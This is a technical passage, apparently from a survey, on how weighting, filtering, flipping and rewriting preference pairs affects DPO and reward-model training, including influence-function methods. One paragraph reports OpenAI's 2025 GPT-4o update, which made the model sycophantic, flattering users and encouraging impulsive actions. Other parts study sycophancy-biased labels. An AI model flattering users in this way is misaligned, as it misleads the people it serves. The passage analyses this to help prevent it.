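Corrado and colleagues' headline gain of 9.42 points is over equal sampling (54.4 versus 45.0 in the last row). The gain over simple pooling is 3.4 points. For chat and safety, equal sampling comes within 0.6 points of the adaptive method with about half the computation. Neither equal sampling nor simple pooling is a safe choice in general, because each clearly loses to the other in one row.

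An average score across subjects can hide a decline in one of them. When three subjects were sampled equally, the score on MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, fell from 49.9% before preference training to 27.7% after it, while measures of instruction-following and safety improved. A developer who looked only at the average would think the model had improved. Choosing weights across subjects therefore requires testing each subject separately and comparing the results with the model's scores before training.

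A failure at OpenAI involved a similar competition between reward signals rather than preference pairs. In late April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

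OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company did not publish the weights, so the effect of the new signal cannot be isolated. But adding a signal does reduce the relative weight of the existing ones. If a primary signal has weight 1 and all the others together have weight 1, the primary signal has half of the total. Adding another signal at weight 0.5 cuts its share to 40%, even though its own weight is unchanged. Adding new preference pairs to a pool likewise reduces the share of the pairs already there.

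OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The measures OpenAI tracks in such user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training.

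## Training again with new weights, and when the weights have no effect

The most direct way to apply pair weights is weighted training, a new DPO run with the weighted loss. Pairs with large weights affect the updates more from the first step. Their effect on the final model depends on how long the run lasts and whether the pairs conflict. A large network can often fit every training example without trading one off against another. In that case, the weights change how fast the network fits each example but may hardly change the final model.

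### Weights that wore off

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They reduced the weight of one class or the other, giving ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and repeated each setting from nine random starting points. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation between the weights and that number.

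The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that had the same weights but different random seeds. The first figure is slightly inflated because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some random variation. Even so, changing the weights 256-fold seems to have affected the labels no more than changing the random seed.

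Flipping 5% of the labels did not restore the effect of the weights, since the network could memorise the wrong labels too. The weights also lost their effect, but more slowly, when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The predictions of the most unevenly weighted models took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and the weights still made a difference in a run of that length.

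Removing examples had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. When they left out part of one class, the networks favoured the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. A network never trains on a pair with weight 0, but given enough time it will fit a pair with weight 0.01. Filtering pairs out therefore still has an effect after a long run, when down-weighting them may not.

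### One pair on its own

A single preference pair that the model can fit without affecting any other shows why this happens. Let m be the pair's margin, meaning the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The margin starts at zero, and the weighted loss is w · log(1 + e^(−m)). Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the margin grows at the rate

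dm/dt = w / (1 + e^m)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^m and integrating from m = 0 gives

e^m + m = 1 + wt

The weight w and the training time t appear only as the product wt, so pairs with weights 1 and 9 follow the same path, which has no end point. The pair with weight 9 moves along it nine times as fast.

Suppose instead that the data contain the same comparison twice with opposite labels, one with weight 9 and the other with weight 1. The two labels push the reward gap d in opposite directions, and d changes at the rate (9 − e^d)/(1 + e^d), which is zero when d = ln 9, or about 2.20. The table compares the two situations.

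| Training time t | Separate pair, weight 1 | Separate pair, weight 9 | Conflicting labels, weights 9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.07 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 6.80 | 2.20 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 11.41 | 2.20 |

For the separate pairs, the difference between the margins also approaches ln 9, but both margins keep growing, so the difference matters less and less. At t = 1, the model gives the recorded label a probability of 61% for the light pair and 89% for the heavy one. At t = 100, the probabilities are 99.0% and 99.9%. With conflicting labels, the weights fix the probability at 90% however long training lasts, which is also why new weights could reverse the preference in the 60/40 example.

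*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) writes the DPO loss in terms of how many times each answer won a given comparison. A comparison with a single label has counts of 1 and 0, and multiplying them by a weight leaves the 0 unchanged.

### From one pair to a whole model

In a real model the pairs share parameters. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out what this implies, starting with linear classifiers. If some setting of the parameters classifies every example correctly, the data are separable. Gradient descent then makes the parameters ever larger, while their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that keeps the nearest examples as far away as possible. The weights don't affect that boundary, which depends only on where the examples lie. For an example with weight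 w and a large margin m, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has a size of about w · e^(−m). Multiplying the weight by 9 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by 2.2, which makes little difference once margins reach the hundreds.

The proof also shows how slowly this happens. The distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

( log n + KL(p\* ‖ w) + M ) / ( γ\* · log t )

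where n is the number of examples, M limits how large or small the weights can be, γ\* is the largest achievable margin, and p\* describes how much each example contributes to the maximum-margin solution. The weights affect only the numerator, while the denominator grows with the logarithm of training time. Halving the bound means squaring the number of steps, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The effect of the weights disappears in the limit, but a practical run may end long before then.

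Xu and colleagues show that the weights determine a unique solution on the part of the data where examples conflict. For neural networks they prove a weaker result, that with vanishingly weak regularisation, the smallest margin, adjusted for the size of the parameters, reaches the same maximum whatever the weights. Two networks can share that margin and still behave differently elsewhere. The proof also requires that scaling all the parameters scales the output by a fixed power, which is not true of modern language models. For these models, the theory can help explain what Byrd and Lipton saw, but it does not guarantee the same result.

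The effect of the weights also depends on the shape of the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the earlier demonstrations all used losses with an exponential tail, a class that includes DPO's logistic loss. If the loss instead fell like 1/m for large margins m, the same derivation would give margins of about (3wt)^(1/3), and a weight of 9 would keep the margin about 2.08 times as large as with a weight of 1, however long training lasted.

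### Early stopping, regularisation and the size of the weights

Stopping early preserves the effect of the weights because a network learns different things at different times. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. With equal weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but not the two rare ones until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it learned all four digits at a similar pace and could tell them apart by step 70.

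They explain this with a simplified model in which the weighted and unweighted versions end at the same solution. Without weights, the network learns to tell the common classes apart about 3.2 (√10) times as fast as the rare ones. A weight ratio of 3.2 makes the speeds equal. Importance weights, which correct for class frequencies, have a ratio of 10, so the best ratio for balanced early learning can be much smaller.

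It can also be larger. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a frozen network in which only the last layer trains, with fewer parameters than examples. The data are then often inseparable, and weights have a lasting effect. For a simple model with squared loss, the weight that equalises the error rates of a rare and a common class is

ρ = π₋/π₊ + ( π₋/π₊ − 1 ) · δ / ( 2π₊ − δ )

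where π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the rare and common classes and δ is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and δ = 0.2, the best weight is 7, although the ratio of the class sizes is only 4. Once δ reaches 0.4, no finite weight equalises the errors. Stromberg and colleagues saw the same tendency in photographs of faces.

These formulas concern classes rather than preference pairs, so a developer cannot use the numbers directly. But they show that a correct importance weight isn't necessarily the best training weight. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes a common adjustment that raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the weights more stable but biased. A developer can reasonably set the strength by trying a few powers, including one above 1, and comparing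 the results on validation pairs from the target distribution.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, preserves the effect of the weights by stopping the margins from growing forever. For the single pair, adding a penalty of (λ/2) · m² to the loss gives a finite optimum where w/(1 + e^m) = λm. At λ = 0.1, weights of 1 and 9 lead to final margins of 1.63 and 3.28, so the heavier pair's margin is about twice as large. At λ = 0.01, the margins are 3.36 and 5.16, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. The effect of the weights therefore depends on the strength of the penalty. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty of 0.001 restored part of the effect in their image networks, but they objected that nobody knows how to choose a penalty that produces the intended weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect,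 probably because it does not limit the size of the parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, preserved some of the effect, for reasons they could not establish.

Vo (2025) re-examined these findings in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* and confirmed most of them. Vo trained a similar network on cats and dogs for 500 epochs, with weight ratios up to 128:1. Models trained with different weights converged on the same share of predictions for each class at around epoch 230. When the classes were the same size, L2 regularisation again preserved an effect of the weighting, but dropout did not.

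Vo found that weighting did not correct class imbalances of up to 16:1, with or without L2 regularisation. This matters because unequal groups are the usual reason for weighting. Vo suspects that the varying amount of training data contributed to the result, and with three runs per setting the conflict remains unresolved. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, weighting did correct the imbalance, and the correction persisted after 10,000 epochs, even for a small neural network that could separate the data. A further test, on a shift in the mix of animals and vehicles, is largely uninformative because all the models scored about 50%, which is chance level on a task with two possible answers.

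### What this means for DPO

Preference data resemble the separate pairs more than the conflicting labels, since most comparisons appear once, with one label. Comparisons can still conflict early in training, when the model is learning general patterns. If raters prefer the longer answer on some prompts and the shorter one on others, no single rule about length fits both, and the weights influence how strongly the model favors one length over the other. As the model learns to treat each prompt separately, the conflict disappears, and the weights probably lose much of their influence.

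β does not prevent this. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an answer that always loses. Because a unanimous preference calls for an infinite reward gap, the best DPO model gives the losing answer a probability of zero at any β. With small samples, the problem arises even when real preferences are mixed. If 80% of people prefer an answer, a single label will always look unanimous, and three labels will all favour that answer about half the time. In a toy experiment with three answers and one label for each pair of them, DPO ended up always giving the same answer, at every strength of the penalty.

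The derivation above shows what β does instead. Let h be the change in the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The margin is then βh, and the equation becomes

e^(βh) + βh = 1 + wβ²t

For any positive β, h grows without limit. At t = 100 and β = 1, the odds of the chosen answer rise by a factor of about 100 at weight 1 and 900 at weight 9. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 84 at weight 1 and a billion at weight 9. Lowering β therefore increases the weights' effect on the model's answers, but it does so by moving the model extremely far from the reference through the heavily weighted pairs.

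Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is less exposed to this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite, so β still keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Some theory for DPO rules the problem out by assumption. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) assumes that the log-ratios are finite and that the loss reaches its minimum, but the loss has no minimum if the model can fit each pair separately. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) raises a practical concern about mathematics, where one answer is plainly right and the other wrong. The two solutions often share many tokens, so driving the wrong one's probability towards zero can damage the right one too.

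Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, IPO, which trains each pair towards a fixed log-odds change of 1/(2β). If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the preferred one ends at 62% for β = 1 and 99.3% for β = 0.1. The fixed target stops the log-odds from growing without limit, but the weights still don't affect where separate pairs end up. If h is the log-odds change, the weighted squared loss w · (h − 1/(2β))² is zero at the same h for every positive w.

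Measurements on a language model suggest overfitting usually becomes a problem before the weights lose their effect. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with the method it proposes, χPO, on summaries of Reddit posts. χPO replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in the DPO loss with the sum of the ratio and its logarithm, which penalises large increases in the ratio much more heavily. The table shows win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

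| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

These runs used equal weights, so they do not measure how the effect of weights fades. But a second epoch made DPO 5.5 points worse at the usual β of 0.05, while the weights in the BERT experiment took more than 100 epochs to lose their effect. A model trained with DPO long enough for the weights to stop mattering will probably be bad.

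The more immediate risk is that heavy weights cause overfitting earlier. In the derivation, one epoch at weight 5 moves a separate pair as far as five epochs at weight 1. Real training differs because many optimisers rescale their steps, but a high product of weight and epochs is still a useful warning sign. If an unweighted model starts to decline after two epochs, a normalised weight of 5 is risky even in a single epoch.

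One epoch is therefore the sensible starting point for weighted DPO, with the β that worked best for the unweighted run. Lowering β is a poor way to strengthen weights that seem too weak. Because the effect of the weights depends on when training stops, the developer should choose the weights and the stopping point together, saving the model several times during the run and testing each version on validation pairs from the target distribution. Repeating Byrd and Lipton's comparison also helps. If a weighted and an unweighted model disagree on no more validation pairs than two unweighted models trained with different random seeds, the weights have had no measurable effect.

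### What no weights can supply

Stopping training at the right time cannot help if the data lack the comparison the developer needs. Each pair pulls the parameters in some direction, and the total update is the weighted sum of those pulls. A weight changes only the strength of a pair's pull, so it cannot reverse that pull or create one missing from the data.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, and in each one the chosen answer is longer and more accurate than the rejected one. The labels fit a preference for accuracy, for length or for both, and no set of weights can separate the two. If the chosen answer in one pair is instead more accurate but shorter, weights can help. Giving that pair a weight of 99 and leaving the others at 1 cancels the initial pull towards length, assuming all the differences are of similar size. But the effective sample size falls to about 4, and the result depends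 almost entirely on whether that pair's label is right.

The same limit applies to individual answers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where the data compare only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two and leaves the third free. If the ratio should be 3 to 1, probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60% fit the data as well as 60%, 20% and 20%. The third answer's probability depends on the model's starting point and on the side effects of training. Adding a comparison between the second and third answers would fix it, because the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single reward, so the two comparisons also determine the difference in reward between the first and third.

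Preference data often cover the desired behaviour only partly, so researchers measure how well they cover it. Huang and colleagues average π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the answers of the desired model π, assuming that the pairs come from the reference model. This coefficient is 1 if the two models are identical, and about 25 if the desired model gives half of its answers in a form that the reference model uses 1% of the time. The number of pairs that χPO needs grows in proportion to it. DPO has weaker guarantees because they depend on the worst-covered model that training could produce, not just on the desired one. In a constructed example, DPO's error shrinks only as 1/log n, even with the best β, so going from 100 pairs to 10,000 halves the error, while the same increase cuts χPO's error to about a tenth.

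Reused pairs often come from models other than the reference model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines coverage by the answers in the dataset, which suits this case better. Coverage in the reference model still matters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated for answers that the reference model gives a very low probability.

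Some failures appear only in text that the trained model writes itself. For example, a model might make a mistake in the third step of a solution and then build on it, even though no answer in the dataset goes wrong at that step. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on existing pairs can improve how a model ranks the curated answers while leaving errors of this kind mostly uncorrected. New pairs made from the model's current answers can show such errors. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) describes the main trade-off as better coverage from collecting preferences during training in exchange for more computation.

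Before training, a developer can check a sample of the preference pairs for the worst gaps. For each behaviour the weights are meant to encourage, the sample should include some pairs whose answers are similar except that the chosen one shows the behaviour and the rejected one does not. If there are none, the developer needs new pairs. If there are only a handful, writing a few dozen more is usually safer than giving the existing ones very large weights.

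## Estimating the effect of new weights without a training run

A developer often has several candidate sets of weights and can't afford a training run for each. An influence function takes less compute. It estimates how an already trained model's parameters would change if the weights of some pairs changed, using only gradients and curvature at the current parameters. In principle, the developer could add the estimated change to the parameters and skip the run. This works almost perfectly for a small linear reward model, but there is no evidence yet that it works for a whole language model. Researchers who computed influence scores on preference data used them to select pairs and then trained again.

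### Deriving the estimate

Let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss on pair i, and suppose that training with equal weights has reached a minimum of the total loss. At that point the gradients of all the pairs cancel:

Σ_i ∇ℓ_i(θ) = 0

A model trained with new weights would have parameters θ_w at which the weighted gradients cancel, so Σ_i w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ_w) = 0. Close to θ, each gradient changes roughly in proportion to the distance moved, which means that ∇ℓ_i(θ_w) ≈ ∇ℓ_i(θ) + ∇²ℓ_i(θ)(θ_w − θ). Putting this into the weighted condition and subtracting the unweighted one gives

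θ_w ≈ θ − H_w⁻¹ Σ_i (w_i − 1) ∇ℓ_i(θ), with H_w = Σ_i w_i ∇²ℓ_i(θ)

This is one step of Newton's method, a standard procedure for finding a minimum. If all the weights are close to 1, H_w is close to the unweighted sum H = Σ_i ∇²ℓ_i(θ), and using H instead gives the influence estimate:

θ_w ≈ θ − H⁻¹ Σ_i (w_i − 1) ∇ℓ_i(θ)

H is the Hessian, a matrix of the loss's second derivatives with one row and one column for every parameter. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where many pairs already constrain the parameters, the loss curves steeply and extra weight on one pair moves them only a little, while in a flat direction the same weight moves them much further. Multiplying the gradient from the new weights by H⁻¹ accounts for this curvature and gives the estimated change in the parameters.

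The example with 60 labels for a long answer and 40 for a short one is easy to check because its only parameter is the reward gap d. At d = 0.405, each short-answer label has a gradient of 0.6, and each of the 100 labels adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the Hessian, so H = 24. Raising the weight of the 40 short-answer labels from 1 to 1.1 changes the total gradient by 40 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 2.4. The estimated gap therefore falls by 2.4/24 = 0.1 to 0.305, and the exact value is 0.310.

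At weight 3, the push is 48 and the estimated gap is 0.405 − 2 = −1.59, far from the exact −0.693. With the estimated gap, the long answer wins 17% of comparisons instead of 33%. A Newton step using the reweighted Hessian, 180 × 0.24 = 43.2, gives −0.706. A second step, with the gradient and Hessian recomputed at the new point, gives −0.693.

| Weight on the 40 dissenters | Influence estimate | One Newton step | Exact gap |
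|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deleted) | 1.41 | 2.07 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.305 | 0.309 | 0.310 |
| 3 | −1.59 | −0.706 | −0.693 |
| 9 | −7.59 | −1.50 | −1.79 |

Raising the weight from 1 to w lowers the exact gap by ln w. The influence estimate predicts a drop of w − 1, which is the tangent to ln w at w = 1. The estimate is close when w is within about 10% of the starting weight, but poor at the weights of 3, 5 or 9 that developers tend to consider.

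The same problem arises when labels are deleted. Removing one dissenting label changes the gap by 0.0253, close to the influence estimate of 0.0250. Forty such estimates add up to 1.0, but removing all forty labels leaves a unanimous set whose best gap is infinite. Influence scores are therefore more reliable for ranking individual pairs than for predicting the effect of changing many pairs together.

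### Approximating the Hessian

A language model has so many parameters that its full Hessian is too large to store. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) computed influence scores for a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. They had fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. That still left 42 million trainable parameters, whose Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries.

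Min and colleagues built on DataInf, a formula that approximates the curvature from the gradients of individual pairs. DataInf inverts each pair's contribution separately and averages the results, so the calculation needs only dot products between gradients. For 100,000 pairs, the gradients would fill 15.6 terabytes. They shuffled each gradient, randomly reversed some signs and summed the entries in bins, which roughly preserves the dot products and cuts the storage to 24.4 gigabytes. Compression took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took about 92 seconds.

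Another approach, the conjugate gradient method, finds H⁻¹g for a gradient g without inverting a matrix. It improves a guess step by step, and each step needs only the product of the Hessian and one vector, which takes about as much computation as a few gradient calculations. A third approximation, EK-FAC, handles each layer separately. It describes the layer's curvature with two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and corrects for the errors this causes. According to *Explaining undesirable model behavior*, researchers had used such approximations on models of up to 52 billion parameters by 2023.

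Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix takes the least computation. This treats the loss as equally curved in every direction, so a pair's score is the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of whatever the developer cares about. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept Influence* that first-order approximations match or beat standard influence functions at finding the training data behind unwanted behaviour, at more than 20 times the speed.

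Another problem remains even with better arithmetic. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the Hessian of a large model is singular, meaning the loss is completely flat in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. The inverse then exists, but the estimated movement in the flat directions depends mostly on the constant the developer chose.

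### Refitting a linear reward head

These difficulties largely vanish if only the last layer of a reward model changes. The frozen network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y). Write δ_i for the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The weighted Bradley–Terry loss, with an L2 penalty of strength λ, becomes

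L(θ) = −Σ_i w_i log σ(θᵀδ_i) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

This is ordinary logistic regression. For any positive λ the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and its Hessian is

H_w = Σ_i w_i p_i(1 − p_i) δ_i δ_iᵀ + λI, with p_i = σ(θᵀδ_i)

A developer can start from the old θ and take Newton steps, shortening any that would raise the loss, until the gradient is practically zero. This produces the same head as refitting from scratch, to within rounding error. The reward gap in the 60/40 example is a head of this kind with a single feature, which is why two steps were enough.

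Real heads are bigger but still manageable. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) fits linear Bradley–Terry models to features from a frozen text encoder that outputs 4,096 numbers per option. The full Hessian would have about 17 million entries, and a computer could invert it in seconds. The paper makes the problem much smaller by projecting the features onto 10 or 15 directions with readable names, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. In experiments with about 900 people, guiding the model towards such directions improved its predictions of unseen choices. The paper's loss has no pair weights, but adding them would require only the w_i above.

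The penalty is necessary. With fewer pairs than the 4,096 features, some head will usually rank every pair correctly, and the unpenalised loss then has no minimum for the Newton steps to converge to.

Refitting the head gives an exact result for the head, but doesn't show how the new weights would change the rest of the reward model. If the frozen features don't distinguish an accurate answer from a merely confident one, no weighting of the preference pairs will make the reward distinguish them, whereas retraining the whole reward model might change the features.

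### Why a deep network gives no such assurance

The influence formula is derived at a minimum of the loss, but a model trained with DPO for one epoch is rarely at one. In the earlier example of a single separate pair, the margin is 0.44 at training time t = 1 and weight 1. Training for the same time at weight 1.1 would raise it by 0.039. The formula predicts a rise of 0.164, more than four times the correct value, because it estimates the change at convergence and this run stops before that. The estimate is this far off even though the change in weight is small.

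The loss of a deep network is also not convex. It can curve downwards in some directions, where an undamped Newton step may move towards a higher loss. Damping limits the step but makes it less like the change that retraining would cause. Training on the same data with different random seeds can also produce different models, so there is no single retrained model for the estimate to match.

A Newton update might still work on a language model. A small, damped step on LoRA parameters might come close to a retrained model when the data weights change only modestly. But no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied an influence or Newton update to an aligned language model and checked the result against retraining. A proper check would retrain several models and test whether the updated model differs from them more than they differ from each other, both on validation pairs and in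 written answers.

### Influence scores on preference data

Most researchers ask for less than a new set of parameters. They want to know which pairs help or harm on a validation set, and so combine the influence estimate with the gradient of the validation loss:

I_i = −∇L_val(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ)

A positive score means that giving pair i more weight should raise the validation loss, so the pair is suspect. The score depends as much on the validation set as on the pair.

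Min and colleagues tested whether such scores could find biased labels. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In a second dataset they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, as rated by two language models. The validation sets contained pairs whose chosen answers were short, or not sycophantic. A randomly drawn flipped pair got a worse score than a randomly drawn unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing. Simpler measures, such as the reward model's own confidence, reached at most 62%. GPT-4o, asked to pick the better answer after seeing three examples, found fewer of the flipped labels at the same false-alarm rate.

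An 80% success rate in such contests still produces many false alarms when errors are rare. To catch 80% of the length-biased labels, a developer would also have to flag about a third of the sound ones. Out of 15,000 pairs, that means about 790 correct flags and 4,700 wrong ones, or one correct flag in seven. Flags at the top of the ranking are more accurate. When people reexamined the unaltered dataset without seeing its labels, they disagreed with 47 of the 100 labels ranked most harmful for length bias, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33.

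The validation set needed only about 50 pairs, but the score depended on which pairs were used. The score for length fell from 80% to 62% with pairs from a different dataset. It fell to 20% with pairs whose chosen answers were long, because the method then treated the length-biased labels as the helpful ones.

Min and colleagues flipped the suspect labels and retrained the reward model, rather than updating it with the influence formula. In the length experiment, flipping 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy on pairs with short chosen answers from 49.9% to 64.1%, but lowered it on pairs with long chosen answers from 44.9% to 38.1%. Overall accuracy, weighted by the sizes of the two sets, rose only from 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The change mostly replaced one length preference with another. The sycophancy result is more encouraging, because overall accuracy rose from 64%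 to 70%, though on only 321 pairs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, question whether the pairs with the most helpful scores are the best to keep. They trained two small models with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, scored each pair's influence with the Hessian replaced by the identity, and split the pairs into three equal groups by score. They then continued training on each group separately. The lowest-scoring pairs worsened performance on held-out data. The highest-scoring pairs helped at first, but then the held-out loss rose while the average reward margin kept growing, a sign that the model was fitting a narrow set of pairs. Only the middle group gave steady improvement, so their truncated influence function keeps only the middle of the ranking.

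They attribute the failure at the top to the validation set, which reflects what people want only imperfectly. The missing Hessian may also contribute, because without it a pair with an unusually large gradient gets an extreme score even when many other pairs already provide the same information. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Scoring 5,000 pairs this way took about ten hours for a one-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the gradients with each pair's implicit reward margin and the difference between its loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the validation set. Both need only forward passes. Selecting pairs in the middle range of both measures took five minutes, and the slower method also selected at least 70% of those pairs.

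With this shortcut they selected between 52% and 64% of UltraFeedback and retrained five models with DPO. After training on the selected data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 beat its starting model in 87.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 78.4% with all the data and 75.9% with a random selection of the same size. The headline average gain of 13.58% is relative. For this Llama model under DPO, the gain averaged 8.8 percentage points over four benchmarks. A Llama trained only on the discarded pairs still beat the starting model about 61% of the time. The selections differed between model families, so scores computed for one model may not suit its successor.

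Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used the conjugate gradient method on a much smaller problem. They trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, leaving out the texts that were summarised, and scored the pairs against 100 validation pairs. Removing the worst-scoring 10% and retraining from the original checkpoint raised accuracy on 1,000 test pairs by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

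Their comparison with the identity shortcut is more informative. The shortcut did about as well as random removal at finding harmful pairs, but better than the full influence score at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the full method's top 30% left it at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that harmful pairs lie where the loss curves sharply, so the Hessian matters most there. If so, the shortcut is least suitable for finding harmful pairs, which is what most developers want to do, although one small dataset isn't enough to confirm this.

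| Study | Hessian | What changed in the data | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | DataInf with compressed gradients | Suspect labels flipped | Reward model retrained |
| Zhang and colleagues | Identity, then a cheaper proxy | Middle-scoring pairs kept | Language model retrained with DPO |
| Fein and Aranguiz-Dias | Conjugate gradient | Worst-scoring pairs removed | Reward model retrained |

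### Lowering a weight, dropping, flipping or rewriting

Suppose a developer suspects that 20 of the 40 dissenting labels in the example are wrong. Halving their weight raises the reward gap from 0.405 to 0.693, dropping them raises it to 1.099, and flipping them raises it to 1.386. Flipping has the largest effect because it removes 20 labels from one side and adds them to the other.

Flipping labels is also the riskiest choice when the flags are unreliable. Of the 100 most suspect labels in Min and colleagues' length survey, people judged 47 wrong and 38 right, with 15 ties. Flipping all 100 would correct 47 labels but make 38 correct ones wrong. Dropping them would remove the 47 errors and lose the 38 correct labels, but add no new errors. Flipping makes sense only where wrong labels clearly outnumber right ones, which rules it out for the flags from Reliability-Weighted DPO, at most half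 of which are correct.

Flipping can work well when the developer knows what is wrong with the labels. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses text as a small number of active features, to break preference data down into features that people can read. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. When they relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% without reducing general performance. They chose which labels to change by content and had a reason to think them wrong, which a high influence score alone does not provide.

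Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared reweighting influential examples with rewriting their responses. They used demonstrations, each with one instruction and one response, rather than preference pairs. They wanted models to decline questions that have no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC, they ranked the examples by their estimated effect on this behaviour and took 2.5% of the data from each end. They then doubled the weight of these examples, deleted them, or replaced their responses with ones that declined to answer or did the opposite. They tested each variant with a new training run from the same base model, keeping the data in the same order.

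Doubling and deleting had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights did no better. Rewriting worked in both directions. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that the models declined after rewriting to encourage declining.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
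| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

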